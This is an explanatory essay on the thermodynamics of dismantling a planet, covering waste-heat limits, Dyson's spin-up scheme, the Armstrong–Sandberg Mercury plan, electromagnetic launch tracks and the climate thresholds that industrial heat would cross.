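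A hotter radiator sheds heat faster but leaves a smaller temperature drop for a heat engine to use. Even so, *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) concludes that a star-scale industry's waste heat would probably appear as infrared or even visible light, which corresponds to radiators at a few hundred to a few thousand kelvins.

The melting and boiling points of rock and metal also limit how hot the working surface can be. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, an online essay about dismantling a smaller planet, notes that iron and silicate rock melt at around 2,000 K and boil at around 3,000 K at most. The most heat-resistant solid it mentions, tantalum hafnium carbide, melts at about 4,000 K. A surface at 1,000 K, though far too hot for life, is therefore a reasonable target for purpose-built machinery. At 2,000 K, the machines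 would have to float on magma or hang above it, and at 3,000 K the rock beneath them would boil away.

Refrigeration could protect a few delicate parts. Moving one joule of heat from a computer at 300 K to a radiator at 1,000 K takes at least 2.3 joules of work, all of which also becomes heat. This might be acceptable for control systems, but not for the launchers. The hot end of a refrigerator also has to stay solid, as the essay points out. It predicts that the receivers for beamed power would be the hottest equipment, since they would have to be both good solar panels and very heat-resistant.

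### Sunlight, air and a shrinking planet

The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over its surface. A bare planet at 300 K radiates 460 watts per square metre, so sunlight uses just over half of its capacity to radiate heat, and the 3.4 million years in the table becomes about 7 million. At 1,000 K, the surface radiates 57,000 watts per square metre and sunlight uses less than 0.5% of that, so shading the Earth from the Sun would barely help a fast disassembly.

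An atmosphere matters much more, because it can stop the ground from radiating directly to space. For example, *Emergence of a Habitable Planet* (Zahnle, Arndt and colleagues, 2007) describes how the impact that formed the Moon left the Earth wrapped in hot rock vapour, which took about 1,000 years to cool and condense. The formula predicts roughly the same time. A cloud top at 2,300 K, about the temperature at which rock vapour condenses, would radiate some 2.5 × 10³¹ joules in 1,000 years, which is also the waste heat from a disassembly at an f of 0.1.

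The magma ocean underneath took another 2 million years to freeze at the surface. Zahnle and colleagues attribute the slow cooling to the insulating gas above it, and tides raised by the new Moon supplied extra heat. Even if the whole mantle had frozen in that time, the heat released by freezing would have averaged only about 50 watts per square metre, whereas bare rock at 1,300 °C radiates 350,000. *The Emergence of an Urable Earth* cites a model in which the first ocean condensed after about 1.5 million years, and notes that such results depend heavily on how much water and carbon dioxide the atmosphere held.

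Fast disassembly would therefore require removing the air and water early or putting the radiators above them. Lifting the oceans off the planet takes only about 0.04 per cent of the Earth's binding energy, so this would add little to the total. But heating the deeper rock would release more gas, which would also need to be removed.

The formula also assumes that the Earth keeps its present surface area, but a smaller planet has less surface to radiate from. For a uniform ball, adding up the time shell by shell gives a total 5/3 as long. The real Earth fares worse because of its dense core. In the two-layer planet used earlier to estimate the binding energy, the total time is about 2.2 times the figure in the table, which turns 27,000 years into about 60,000. Removing the core takes only 18 per cent of the lifting energy but 44 per cent of the time, since the bare core has less than a third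 of the Earth's present surface. (The core would swell as the pressure came off, which would shorten this stage somewhat.)

### The heat already inside

Digging down also releases the 1 to 2 × 10³¹ joules of heat stored in the Earth's interior. Macmillan's *Earth's Internal Temperature* traces this heat to the impacts that built the planet, the sinking of iron to form the core and the decay of radioactive elements. Resilience's *Warm and fuzzy on geothermal?* puts the heat from continuing decay at about 34 terawatts for the whole mantle. Over 27,000 years, this adds roughly a millionth as much heat as the machines would release at an f of 0.1.

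The heat already stored in the Earth is a much bigger problem. At an f of 0.1, it adds 40 to 80 per cent to the waste heat that must be removed. At an f of 0.01, it is four to eight times the waste heat, so building better launchers stops helping much. If all the rock and iron had to cool before leaving, disassembly would take 11,000 to 22,000 years with the surface at 1,000 K, even with perfect launchers.

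Heat becomes harder to shed towards the end of disassembly. *Planetary Resource Extraction and Disassembly*, an article from the shared science-fiction setting Orion's Arm, depicts this effect, though as fiction it isn't evidence. As the planet shrinks, heat from its core forces the builders to add ever larger radiators, and machines that tolerate very high temperatures do the last stages.

### Radiators above the ground

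Covering the ground with fins would barely increase the heat the Earth radiates, because the fins mostly radiate onto one another. An object at a single temperature, whatever its shape, can't radiate more than a smooth surface stretched tightly around it. To radiate four times as much heat as the bare Earth at the same temperature, the radiators would have to extend to at least twice the Earth's radius, nearly 6,400 km above the ground.

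*Planetary Dismantlement*, an online discussion from 1999, suggests shedding heat through radiator panels on top of diamond-like towers that machines would grow from the ground. The planet's effective surface would expand as more heat needed to escape, and gaps between the panels would let power beams through. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* suggests hanging heat exchangers from orbital rings, which are hoops of material that would circle a planet fast enough to hold up stationary platforms.

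To finish in a century at an f of 0.1, with radiators at 1,000 K, the industry would need a radiating area about 270 times the Earth's surface. A sphere with that area would have a radius of about 105,000 km, more than a quarter of the distance to the Moon. At 1 kg per square metre, the panels would weigh 1.4 × 10¹⁷ kg, less than a thousandth as much as the top kilometre of land. Holding the panels up and getting heat to them would be much harder than finding the material.

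Cooler radiators would need more area, 120 times as much at 300 K. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) estimates that radiating the Sun's whole output at 255 K would take the area of a sphere as wide as the Earth's orbit. That looks too low. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, a sphere of that size would radiate that power at about 394 K, and radiating it at 255 K would take nearly six times the area.

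### Coolant

A coolant would have to carry the heat up to these radiators. If each kilogram carried 1 MJ, removing the waste heat at an f of 0.1 would mean pumping about four times the Earth's mass of coolant up and back down. Spread over a thousand years, the flow would be nearly four million times that of the Amazon.

Raising a kilogram of coolant to a radiator 1,000 km up takes about 8.5 MJ. A closed loop could recover most of this energy as the coolant descends, but if the loop lost more than an eighth of it, pumping would add more heat than the coolant removed. For radiators much higher up, the losses would have to be under about 2 per cent.

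Throwing the coolant away would be worse, because boiling a kilogram of cold water absorbs 2.6 MJ, while launching it from today's Earth at an f of 0.1 releases 6.3 MJ of waste heat. Even boiling all the oceans would absorb only about one part in 7,000 of the waste heat from dismantling the whole planet.

Pushing the heat down into the planet has a similar problem. At an f of 0.1, the heat would warm the whole Earth by 3,500 to 4,000 degrees, assuming nothing melted or boiled. In practice, most of the heat would stay near the surface unless machines mixed it deeper.

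### Shipping the rock out hot

The industry has to launch the rock anyway, so the rock can serve as the coolant. Hot mantle rock would carry away its stored heat, about 2 MJ per kilogram, and cool in space. This removes most of the problem of the Earth's internal heat.

Departing rock can also carry away some of the machines' waste heat. Heating it until it melts completely, at up to 1,800 °C, would absorb about another 1 MJ per kilogram, or 2.4 per cent of the average lifting work. If f were below about 0.024, the rock could therefore in principle remove all the waste heat, and radiation from the planet's surface would no longer set a minimum time. At an f of 0.01, the rock would need to leave only about 350 degrees hotter than it was in the ground. At an f of 0.1, it could remove only a quarter of the waste heat, and disassembly would still take more than 20,000 years with the surface at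 1,000 K.

Heat flows on its own only from hotter things to colder ones, so to pass heat to their molten cargo, the launchers would have to run hotter than the cargo or use heat pumps, which produce more heat. The melt would need ceramic containers or a frozen crust thick enough to survive the launch.

A fast schedule would also fill the sky with hot rock. If the whole planet left over a century, evenly in all directions and at just above escape speed, there would be enough 10 cm pieces overhead to cover the sky more than twenty times, and the ground could hardly radiate heat to space. Pieces 10 m wide would block only about a fifth of the sky, but they would take months to cool. Narrow streams would leave most of the sky clear, but the rock within each stream would cool more slowly.

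### Putting the losses in space

Another approach is to move the inefficient part of the launch away from the planet. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* describes a "sky scoop", a heavy cup-shaped satellite that would swoop close to the surface and catch rock thrown a few hundred metres up. About half the energy the satellite gave up would become heat, which the satellite would radiate in space. Throwing a kilogram of rock 300 m up takes only 3 kilojoules, so very little heat would stay on the ground.

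Scooping up material with a satellite would be much harder on Earth than on Mercury. The satellite would arrive at about 11 km per second, and the collision would release 63 MJ for each kilogram it caught, roughly four times the energy needed to vaporise rock. An iron satellite would need about a hundred times the mass of its catch to limit its warming to about 1,000 degrees, and the atmosphere would have to be removed first. The essay does not specify how large the scoops would have to be or how soon each could return for another load.

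The essay also considers antimatter charges that would blast large amounts of rock off the surface at once. The ground could get extremely hot and radiate quickly between blasts, because there would be no machinery on it to protect. But explosions would probably put at least as much energy into heat as into lifting rock, which means an f of at least 1. With an f of 1 at 3,000 K, disassembly would still take 3,400 years, twice as long as careful machines would need with an f of 0.1 at 2,000 K.

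*What kinds of grand futures are there?* suggests boiling the planet into space and collecting the dust as it condenses, and *Planetary Dismantlement* describes layers of mesh that would catch different elements as the vapour cooled. At ordinary boiling temperatures, the vapour would be far too cool for most of it to escape the Earth's gravity. It would have to be hotter than 300,000 K for the average iron atom to move at escape speed. Some could escape at lower temperatures, because the fastest atoms can leave a cooler gas and an expanding gas pushes itself outwards. But even with the Sun's whole output directed at it, an Earth of the present size would settle at about 60,000 K and radiate most of that energy away as light. The vapour would escape more easily once the planet had lost most of its mass.

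### From millennia to decades

Better machines and a hotter surface can cut the time from tens of thousands of years to centuries. If the machines lose 1 joule as heat for every 100 joules of lifting (f = 0.01) and the surface is at 2,000 K, the waste heat alone would take about 380 years to radiate, allowing for the planet's shrinking surface area. To cut this to 50 years at the same temperature, total losses from reception, digging and launch could be no more than about 0.13 joules per 100 joules of lifting. Even the best large electrical transformers, which only change voltage, lose a few tenths of a per cent.

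Dismantling the Earth in decades is physically possible if the machines lose no more than about 2 per cent and the departing rock carries the heat away, or if scoops or something similar move nearly all the losses into space. Radiators that reached geostationary orbit, where a satellite keeps pace with the turning Earth, could also make it possible. They would have up to 44 times the planet's surface area, and that area wouldn't shrink as the planet did. With an f of 0.01 and radiators at 1,000 K, the waste heat would take about 60 years to leave, provided the rock still carried away its own heat.

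Once heat is the limit, adding more solar collectors can't shorten the job. A perfectly black coating would radiate perhaps a tenth more heat than bare rock. Launching the rock hot would remove some heat, but not enough to make up for an inefficient industry. At an f of 1, launching each kilogram would produce an average of 42 MJ of waste heat, nearly three times as much as that kilogram could absorb even if it left as vapour.

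## Two published plans for taking a planet apart

Two published plans describe how to dismantle a planet in enough detail to check against the limits on energy and heat. In 1966 Freeman Dyson proposed spinning a planet until rock flew off its equator. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, proposed launching Mercury into space piece by piece, using power from solar collectors made from the planet's own material. Either method might be applied to the Earth, though the Earth would be much harder to dismantle than Mercury.

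### Dyson's spin-up

Dyson wanted to know what a very advanced civilisation could build, because astronomers might be able to see it. In 1960 he had suggested that such a civilisation might surround its star with a swarm of habitats and collectors, which would take about as much material as Jupiter contains. In his 1966 paper, *The Search for Extraterrestrial Technology*, he considered where the material could come from. One of his rules for the exercise allowed only technology that people in 1965 could understand, according to *Galactic-scale macro-engineering* (2014). *Dyson Spheres* (2020) summarises his conclusions: nothing in physics forbids rigid structures up to a million kilometres across in space, such structures can be very light, and builders could in principle take planets apart to make them.

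In Web of Stories' *The Dyson sphere*, an interview recorded in 1998, Dyson said he was only pointing out that aliens might have done it, not recommending it. He credited the idea to the novelist Olaf Stapledon.

In Armagh Planetarium's description, the builders lay a metal grid over the planet, and enormous solar-powered satellites apply strong magnetic fields to it. A magnetic field pushes sideways on a current that crosses it. This force turns an electric motor, and here it turns the planet. An equal and opposite force acts on the satellites, so they lose orbital momentum as the planet gains spin, and a steady stream of them has to keep passing overhead.

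Freitas (1979), in *Xenology*, describes the grid as cables running along the lines of latitude. Those cables alone couldn't turn the planet, because their magnetic field would be symmetrical about the planet's axis. Some current also has to flow across the lines of latitude, as it does in a homopolar generator, the device Dyson named in the 1998 interview. This generator is a metal disc that turns in a magnetic field while current flows between its centre and rim. Feeding current into the disc makes it work as a motor.

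### When the equator lets go

Rock on the equator comes loose when gravity is only just strong enough to hold it in a circle. For a planet that stays round, this happens at a rotation period of

T = 2π√(R³/GM)

For the Earth this period is 84 minutes, which means spinning about 17 times faster than now. The ground at the equator would move at 7.9 km per second, the speed of a satellite orbiting just above the surface. Freitas quotes a period of about 100 minutes from Dyson, at which "the equator is just ready to take off into space". The longer period probably allows for the planet's bulge, since gravity at the equator weakens as it moves farther from the centre.

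Rotational energy is ½Iω², where ω is the spin rate and I is the moment of inertia, 8.0 × 10³⁷ kg m² for the Earth. If the Earth rotated once every 84 minutes, its rotational energy would be 6.2 × 10³¹ joules, a quarter of its binding energy. Freitas gives 4 × 10³⁰ joules for spinning up the Earth, which is about ten times too low, since even a 100-minute rotation period corresponds to 4.4 × 10³¹ joules.

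The other three-quarters of the energy is needed after the planet reaches this point. Each piece of rock that leaves carries rotation away with it, so the satellites have to keep pushing to bring the next layer up to speed, which takes roughly another quarter of the binding energy. The rock that comes off is only in a low orbit, where it has half the energy it needs to escape. Moving it away for good takes the remaining half of the binding energy.

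Cables could do some of that last part. If the Earth were turning once every 84 minutes, the end of a cable reaching 1,650 km above the equator would be moving at the local escape speed, so rock released there would escape. The cable would pull outwards on its anchor, but carbon fibre could take the load if the cable were several times thicker at the bottom than at the top. The satellites would still have to supply the energy by driving the planet's spin.

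A real planet wouldn't stay round, because rock is far too weak to hold its shape against forces this large. A uniform ball of liquid with the Earth's density would flatten as it spun faster. When one rotation took about 2 hours 40 minutes, its equator would be about 1,250 km further out than the Earth's is now, and it would start to stretch into a long, tumbling shape. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* predicts that a planet would end up as two bodies orbiting each other, whereas Dyson expected a disc. The Earth's dense core makes it behave somewhat differently from a uniform liquid, so it's hard to say which is right.

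### Time, power and angular momentum

Armagh Planetarium says it would take "tens of thousands of years" to dismantle a planet like Jupiter. Freitas describes Dyson's example as a planet the size of the Earth, but Lunan (2023) says it was Mercury. None of the three gives the power required. Taking the Earth apart in 10,000 to 100,000 years would need an average of 8 × 10¹⁹ to 8 × 10²⁰ watts, or about 0.2 to 2 millionths of the Sun's output.

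*IRAS-based whole-sky upper limit on Dyson Spheres* (2008) reports Dyson's estimate that taking Jupiter apart and rearranging it would use the Sun's entire energy output for 800 years. Taking the Earth apart would use about a week of that output.

Spin-up also needs a source of angular momentum, the quantity of rotation, because it cannot be created. The Earth would need about 9.4 × 10³⁴ kg m² per second more than it has, and the Moon's orbital motion would supply less than a third of that. The satellites could get the required amount by throwing about 2 per cent of the planet's mass backwards as rock, at 11 km per second from ten Earth radii out.

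Sunlight could spin a planet directly, since light exerts a small pressure. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* calculates that all the Sun's light, aimed at one edge of Mercury, would bring its equator to escape speed in about 11 years. By the same calculation, the Earth would reach break-up in around 370 years. But less than 0.002 per cent of the light's energy would go into the spin, and whatever else the ground absorbed would heat it. Using electric power to push against satellites or thrown rock is far more efficient.

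### The Mercury plan

Spin-up yields no rock until the planet is close to breaking up, so the builders need a large power supply before they start. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) avoids this by using material from the planet to expand the power supply as the work proceeds. The paper is about the spread of life between galaxies, and its plan needs a swarm of collectors around the Sun to power the launches. It bases the disassembly on unpublished work by Robert Bradbury.

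The plan is a loop. Machines mine Mercury, launch the material and turn it into solar collectors orbiting the Sun. The collectors beam power back to Mercury, which lets the machines mine and launch more. The 2013 preprint makes these assumptions:

| Quantity | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Starting power source | 1 square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury |
| Sunlight that reaches Mercury as usable power | One third |
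| Share of that power used for launching | One tenth |
| Energy to launch a kilogram | About 9 MJ |
| Time to make material into collectors and place them | 5 years |
| Share of Mercury suitable for collectors | Half |
| Mass of finished collector | 3.92 kg per square metre |

The last figure comes from spreading half of Mercury over a sphere the size of its orbit, which would make a sheet of iron 0.5 mm thick. Armstrong and Sandberg consider that ample, and expect the actual structure to be a film about 0.001 mm thick on a frame of struts.

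With these numbers, they find that dismantling Mercury would take 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years. Armagh Planetarium gives 40 years for the plan. Repeating the calculation with a fixed launch energy gives about 35 years, so the arithmetic is sound.

The growth is so fast because a collector soon produces as much energy as its launch used. Each kilogram launched takes 90 MJ in total and eventually yields about 390 watts, enough to produce 90 MJ in under three days. Nearly all the delay comes from manufacture, which takes five years. If manufacture took two and a half years instead, the same calculation would give about 21 years. If launching took ten times as much energy, it would give about 60 years. Armstrong and Sandberg say the details are "not all that important" as long as the loop works, and their view is reasonable for energy supply. But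 the model includes no limit on heat. They mention only a concern about cooling the core, and suggest the project might be able to use the core's heat.

### Can anyone concentrate sunlight that much?

By the end, Mercury would receive about 10²⁴ watts. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic argued that this breaks the laws of physics, because no arrangement of mirrors or lenses can make a spot brighter than the surface of the Sun. If one could, the spot would become hotter than the Sun, and an engine running between the two would produce work from nothing.

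The rule about mirrors is correct. Mirrors could deliver at most the output of the Sun's surface, 63 million watts per square metre, over the whole of Mercury. That comes to 4.7 × 10²¹ watts, around a 200th of the plan's final power. The critic put the limit at about 10¹⁵ watts, a billionth of what the plan needs, after taking the Sun to be half a million times as wide as Mercury. It is 285 times as wide. The critic's figure can't be right, because Mercury already receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of ordinary sunlight.

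One of the paper's authors replied that the plan doesn't rely on mirrors to deliver the power. The preprint describes large, light mirrors, but they focus sunlight onto engines or solar cells within the swarm, which then beams the power to Mercury. The critic answered that the second law of thermodynamics rules this out too, regardless of the equipment.

The second law doesn't limit how small an area the power can go to. A collector that turns a third of its sunlight into electric power satisfies the law by giving off the other two-thirds as low-temperature heat. A laser running on solar panels can already heat a speck of material to well above the temperature of the Sun's surface. The critic's other objection, that the power would melt the machinery when it arrived, is much stronger.

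### Mercury would overheat

*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* calculates that Mercury's surface would reach 97,000 K if the Sun's whole output ended up as heat there, a hotter case than any in the plan. At the plan's final 10²⁴ watts, with nine-tenths turning into heat, the surface would reach about 21,000 K, which is still several times hotter than the surface of the Sun.

The essay calculates how long the job would take if the surface had to stay cool enough for machinery, assuming one joule of heat for every joule of lifting. The preprint's plan is less efficient, using nine joules on processing and losses for every joule of lifting. The table applies the minimum-time formula to both ratios.

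| Surface temperature | Heat Mercury can radiate | Time at 1 joule of heat per joule of lifting | Time at 9 joules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ W | 13,000 years | 120,000 years |
| 2,000 K | 6.8 × 10¹⁹ W | 840 years | 7,600 years |
| 3,000 K | 3.4 × 10²⁰ W | 170 years | 1,500 years |
| 4,000 K | 1.1 × 10²¹ W | 52 years | 470 years |

The right-hand column is probably too pessimistic. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine an orbiting factory doing the reprocessing, which would keep much of the heat off Mercury, and some of the energy would stay in the refined metal. But even the column next to it gives 52 years at a temperature that melts the most heat-resistant solids. The essay estimates that the surface would reach its heat limit after about two decades. Growth would then stop, with almost all of Mercury still in place.

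In the online discussion, the author who replied about the mirrors accepted that removing waste heat was "by no means trivial" and might slow mining that was too concentrated. He saw this as a reason to mine asteroids instead, because they are spread out. He was more worried about deciding how many of each machine to build, and when.

He also no longer thought the swarm needed a planet. He had come to prefer foils so light that the pressure of sunlight would hold them up against the Sun's gravity. A perfectly reflecting foil would have to weigh about 1.5 grams per square metre. Covering a sphere the size of Mercury's orbit would then take 6.5 × 10¹⁹ kg, about 7 per cent of the mass of Ceres, the largest asteroid. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* likewise suggests making thinner collectors or starting with asteroids. (It also considers smashing Ceres into Mercury to throw some of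 the rock clear, but points out that much of the energy would become heat.)

So the need for solar power is a weak reason to dismantle any planet, let alone the Earth. Living space would be a stronger one. Dyson had in mind a habitable layer two or three metres thick, weighing 2,000 kg per square metre, about 500 times as much as the collectors in the Mercury plan. Narasimha, Safonova and Sivaram (2023), in *Making Habitable Worlds*, object that there isn't enough suitable material. They estimate that only about 13 per cent of Jupiter is usable for building, since most of it is hydrogen and helium, and that all the inner planets together would provide just 42 kg per square metre at the Earth's distance from the Sun. They would rather move whole planets into warmer or cooler orbits.

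### The same plan on the Earth

Nearly every number in the Mercury plan gets worse on the Earth.

| | Mercury | Earth | Earth compared with Mercury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 3.3 × 10²³ kg | 5.97 × 10²⁴ kg | 18 times |
| Binding energy | 1.8 × 10³⁰ J | 2.5 × 10³² J | 140 times |
| Escape speed | 4.25 km/s | 11.2 km/s | 2.6 times |
| Energy to launch the first kilogram | 9 MJ | 63 MJ | 7 times |
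| Sunlight per square metre | 9,100 W | 1,361 W | 0.15 times |
| Lifting energy per square metre of surface | 2.4 × 10¹⁶ J | 4.9 × 10¹⁷ J | 20 times |

At the Earth's distance from the Sun, collectors made from a kilogram of launched rock would take about four months to generate the energy used to launch it, compared with less than three days for Mercury. With the other assumptions unchanged, a loop starting from one square kilometre of panels would still double its power every 21 months and, if heat were no obstacle, finish dismantling the Earth in about a century. Placing the collectors as close to the Sun as Mercury would cut that to around 60 years.

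Heat would stop the work long before then. The last row of the table matters most, because it means the Earth would have to shed 20 times as much heat per square metre at the same efficiency. If nine-tenths of the power turned into heat at the ground, the surface would reach 1,000 K after about 65 years of the century-long schedule. By then the machines would have launched about 4 × 10¹⁸ kg, which is 1 per cent of the top kilometre of land and less than a millionth of the planet.

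The Earth also has an atmosphere, with 10 tonnes of air above each square metre at sea level, so a launcher could not sit on the ground as it can on Mercury. A block of rock a metre thick has a mass of only about 2.7 tonnes per square metre of its front face, so at 11 km per second it would slow down violently and burn. The launchers would have to release their loads above most of the air, or the industry would have to remove the air first. Sending the whole atmosphere to infinity takes only about 3 × 10²⁶ joules, roughly a millionth of the Earth's binding energy.

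Mercury's metal is also easier to reach. Its core starts only about 400 km down, and Armstrong and Sandberg assume the planet is 70 per cent metal. The Earth's core starts about seven times as deep and makes up only a third of the planet's mass.

### Electromagnetic launch and a thousand-year schedule

Dismantling either Mercury or the Earth would require launchers that don't burn propellant. The usual choice is a coilgun, a long row of electromagnets that switch on and off in turn to pull a carrier along a track. At the end, the carrier releases its load, brakes and returns some of its energy to the coils. Armstrong and Sandberg cite theoretical efficiencies close to 100 per cent for superconducting coilguns, and assume at least 50 per cent for the one that would launch their interstellar probes.

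The length of the track depends on how hard the load accelerates:

length = speed² / (2 × acceleration)

Rock can easily withstand an acceleration of 100 times the Earth's gravity. At that acceleration, it would reach escape speed after 64 km of track on the Earth and 9 km on Mercury.

Suppose an industry wanted to remove the whole Earth this way in 1,000 years, or 3.16 × 10¹⁰ seconds. The average flow would be

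5.97 × 10²⁴ kg / 3.16 × 10¹⁰ s ≈ 1.9 × 10¹⁴ kg per second

Every second, the machines would have to launch nearly twice as much as the world economy now extracts in a year. The lifting power would be

2.49 × 10³² J / 3.16 × 10¹⁰ s ≈ 7.9 × 10²¹ watts

If each track launched 1,000 tonnes a second, it would take about 190 million of them. Laid side by side over the entire globe, including today's sea floor, they would be about 40 m apart. At the energy now needed to escape Earth's gravity, each track would use 6.3 × 10¹³ watts, more than three times present human energy use.

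The power supply is less of a problem. At 30 per cent efficiency, the collectors would cover 1.9 × 10¹⁹ square metres at the Earth's distance from the Sun and intercept one part in 14,500 of the Sun's output. If they weighed as much per square metre as those in the Mercury plan, building them would take about a fifth of the rock in the top kilometre of the Earth's land.

Spread over the Earth's present surface, the lifting power is 15 million watts per square metre. Even small losses would make the ground extremely hot:

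| Heat released at the Earth per 100 joules of lifting | Average surface temperature |
|---|---|
| 1 joule | 1,290 K |
| 10 joules | 2,290 K |
| 100 joules | 4,070 K |
| 900 joules (the Mercury plan's split) | 7,040 K |

These temperatures leave out the heat stored in the rock, and they would rise as the planet shrank. If the receivers and the tracks were each 90 per cent efficient, 23 joules would be lost for every 100 joules of useful work, and the temperature would reach about 2,800 K, too hot for tracks lying on the ground to work. A thousand-year schedule therefore needs either very efficient machines that ship the rock out hot or some way to keep the waste heat off the planet.

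### Spin-up compared with launch tracks

Spin-up keeps most of the losses off the planet. The satellites turn sunlight into electricity in space and can radiate the waste heat there. Half of the binding energy goes into rock that has already left the ground. The main loss on the Earth would be electrical resistance in the grid.

That loss could be very small. To reach break-up in 1,000 years, the planet would have to gain rotational energy at about 2 × 10²¹ watts. The magnetic fields at the surface would need to be roughly 0.04 tesla, several hundred times as strong as the Earth's natural field. A sheet of aluminium 10 cm thick could carry the current and would give off about 250 watts of heat per square metre, similar to the sunlight the Earth absorbs and less than a ten-thousandth of the power going into the spin. Freitas's figure for the current, around a microampere per square centimetre,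 is far too low for such a sheet, but would be about right if the current flowed through the full depth of the planet.

Friction inside the Earth would probably produce more heat than the grid. As the planet flattened, the rock would have to flow or break. If it resisted with a stress of 1,000 MPa, this would produce about 5 × 10²⁹ joules of heat, 1 per cent of the rotational energy at break-up. That would warm the planet by less than 100 degrees on average, and most of the heat would stay deep inside. The liquid core would also lag behind the mantle and rub against it, but the heat from this is harder to estimate.

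Spin-up needs no digging either, because the planet's gravity would push rock towards the equator as material left. On the thousand-year schedule, the flow would be equivalent to a band 1,600 km wide rising by a millimetre a second all the way round. Machines in orbit would have to catch the rock and move it on before it fell back or gathered into a new moon. The grid would have to keep working on ground that was stretching and tearing apart, and machines would have to repeatedly re-lay it as the surface left.

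Launch tracks have the advantage that rock starts leaving on the first day. An industry can turn the first loads into collectors and grow from there, as in the Mercury plan. A spin-up project would have to put 6 × 10³¹ joules into the Earth before it got anything back, so it would have to build its satellites from material from the Moon or the asteroids.

An industry could also combine the two plans. If all the tracks pointed west, each launch would speed up the Earth's eastward spin, and once roughly a fifth of the planet had been thrown out, the rest would be spinning fast enough to shed rock by itself. The tracks would still release their waste heat at the ground while launching that first fifth, and this stage takes more energy per kilogram than any later one.

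## When the surface would become uninhabitable

Life can tolerate much less heat than machinery can, and an industry that mined only the top kilometre of land could release more heat than living things can withstand.

### How much warming a given amount of heat causes

Balbi and Lingam estimate the warming with a single equation. At a steady temperature, the surface loses heat as fast as it gains it:

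S(1 − A)/4 + Q = τσT⁴

S is the sunlight at the Earth's distance from the Sun, 1,361 watts per square metre (W/m²), and A is the share of it that the planet reflects, about 0.3. Dividing by four averages the sunlight that hits the Earth's disc over its whole surface. Q is the waste heat per square metre, averaged over the globe. τ accounts for the greenhouse effect and is the effective share of the ground's radiation that escapes to space. It has to be about 0.61 to give today's average temperature of 288 K (15 °C).

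The Earth absorbs about 238 W/m² of sunlight, so the warming is

ΔT = 288 × [(1 + Q/238)^(1/4) − 1]

Balbi and Lingam put present waste heat at about 0.04 W/m². The table gives the warming for that amount and for three larger ones.

| Added heat | Total | Warming from the formula | Warming with feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 W/m² | 2 × 10¹³ W | 0.01 °C | 0.03 °C |
| 1 W/m² | 5.1 × 10¹⁴ W | 0.3 °C | 0.8 °C |
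| 10 W/m² | 5.1 × 10¹⁵ W | 3 °C | About 8 °C |
| 100 W/m² | 5.1 × 10¹⁶ W | 26 °C | Runaway greenhouse |

The last column is higher because the formula keeps τ and A fixed. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas, and a warmer planet has less ice to reflect sunlight. Clouds change too. Goldblatt and Watson (2012), in *The Runaway Greenhouse*, report that climate models generally predict about 3 °C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide, with a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C. A doubling traps about 3.8 W/m² more heat, so the warming is about 0.8 °C for each added watt per square metre, more than twice what the formula gives. Balbi and Lingam expect their results to be underestimates for this reason.

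The formula also averages the heat over Earth's whole surface, but the mines would release most of it on land. If the mines covered 1 per cent of the land at any one time, a global average of 1 W/m² would mean about 340 W/m² at the mines, nearly twice the average sunlight that reaches the ground. Wind would carry much of this heat away, but the surrounding region could become unbearable while the global average temperature was still close to normal.

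### The thresholds for life

A few extra watts per square metre would cause serious climate change. Greenhouse gases from human activity now add 2.7 W/m², according to an estimate cited by Balbi and Lingam. That is nearly 70 times as much as waste heat adds. An industry that released another 2.7 W/m² as heat would eventually warm the Earth by about another 2 °C.

Balbi and Lingam take two biological limits from earlier research. Rapid warming of about 6 °C might cause a global collapse of biodiversity, as the loss of some species leads to the loss of others that depend on them. At about 12 °C, heat stress could make large parts of the world uninhabitable for humans and other placental mammals. The human body cools itself by evaporating sweat, which works badly in hot, humid air. Physiologists measure this danger by wet-bulb temperature, the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth. Above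 a wet-bulb temperature of about 35 °C, even a healthy person resting in the shade eventually overheats, and experiments on volunteers suggest the true limit is a few degrees lower.

Beyond the threshold for a runaway greenhouse, the Earth has no stable temperature at which it could keep its oceans. Goldblatt and Watson explain that a hot, wet atmosphere absorbs almost all the heat radiation from the ground, so only its upper layers radiate to space. Further warming adds vapour below those layers but barely changes their temperature, so the heat the planet radiates levels off at around 300 W/m². If the planet gains more heat than that, the surface keeps warming until it reaches about 1,400 K, when it is hot enough to radiate at wavelengths that water vapour lets through. By then the oceans have completely evaporated.

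Enough waste heat could trigger a runaway greenhouse because, like a brighter Sun, it increases the total heat the planet has to shed. Adding carbon dioxide doesn't increase that total, so it almost certainly can't trigger one by itself. *The Tidal Venus Phenomenon* (2026) describes a natural parallel, in which a star's gravity flexes a planet and heats it from inside. This heating can push the planet into a runaway greenhouse even if starlight alone wouldn't.

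Goldblatt and Watson take 285 W/m² as the lowest value for the limit, about 45 W/m² more than the sunlight the Earth now absorbs. Over the whole Earth, that margin is 2.3 × 10¹⁶ watts. The real margin may be smaller, since a warmer, wetter Earth would absorb more sunlight.

Climate models that include this effect give the threshold as an increase in sunlight. The Earth reflects about 30 per cent of any extra sunlight, so 0.7 watts of waste heat is roughly equivalent to one watt of sunlight. *Validation of Habitable Zone Limits with a New Radiative-Convective Equilibrium Climate Model* (2026) puts the threshold at 1.071 times present sunlight, an increase equivalent to about 17 W/m² of waste heat. *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets* (Leconte, Forget and colleagues, 2013) puts it at an average of 375 W/m² of sunlight, compared with 341 now,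 an increase equivalent to about 24 W/m² of waste heat. *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (2026) cites simulations in which the Earth stays stable up to 1.21 times present sunlight, which would allow about 50 W/m² of waste heat.

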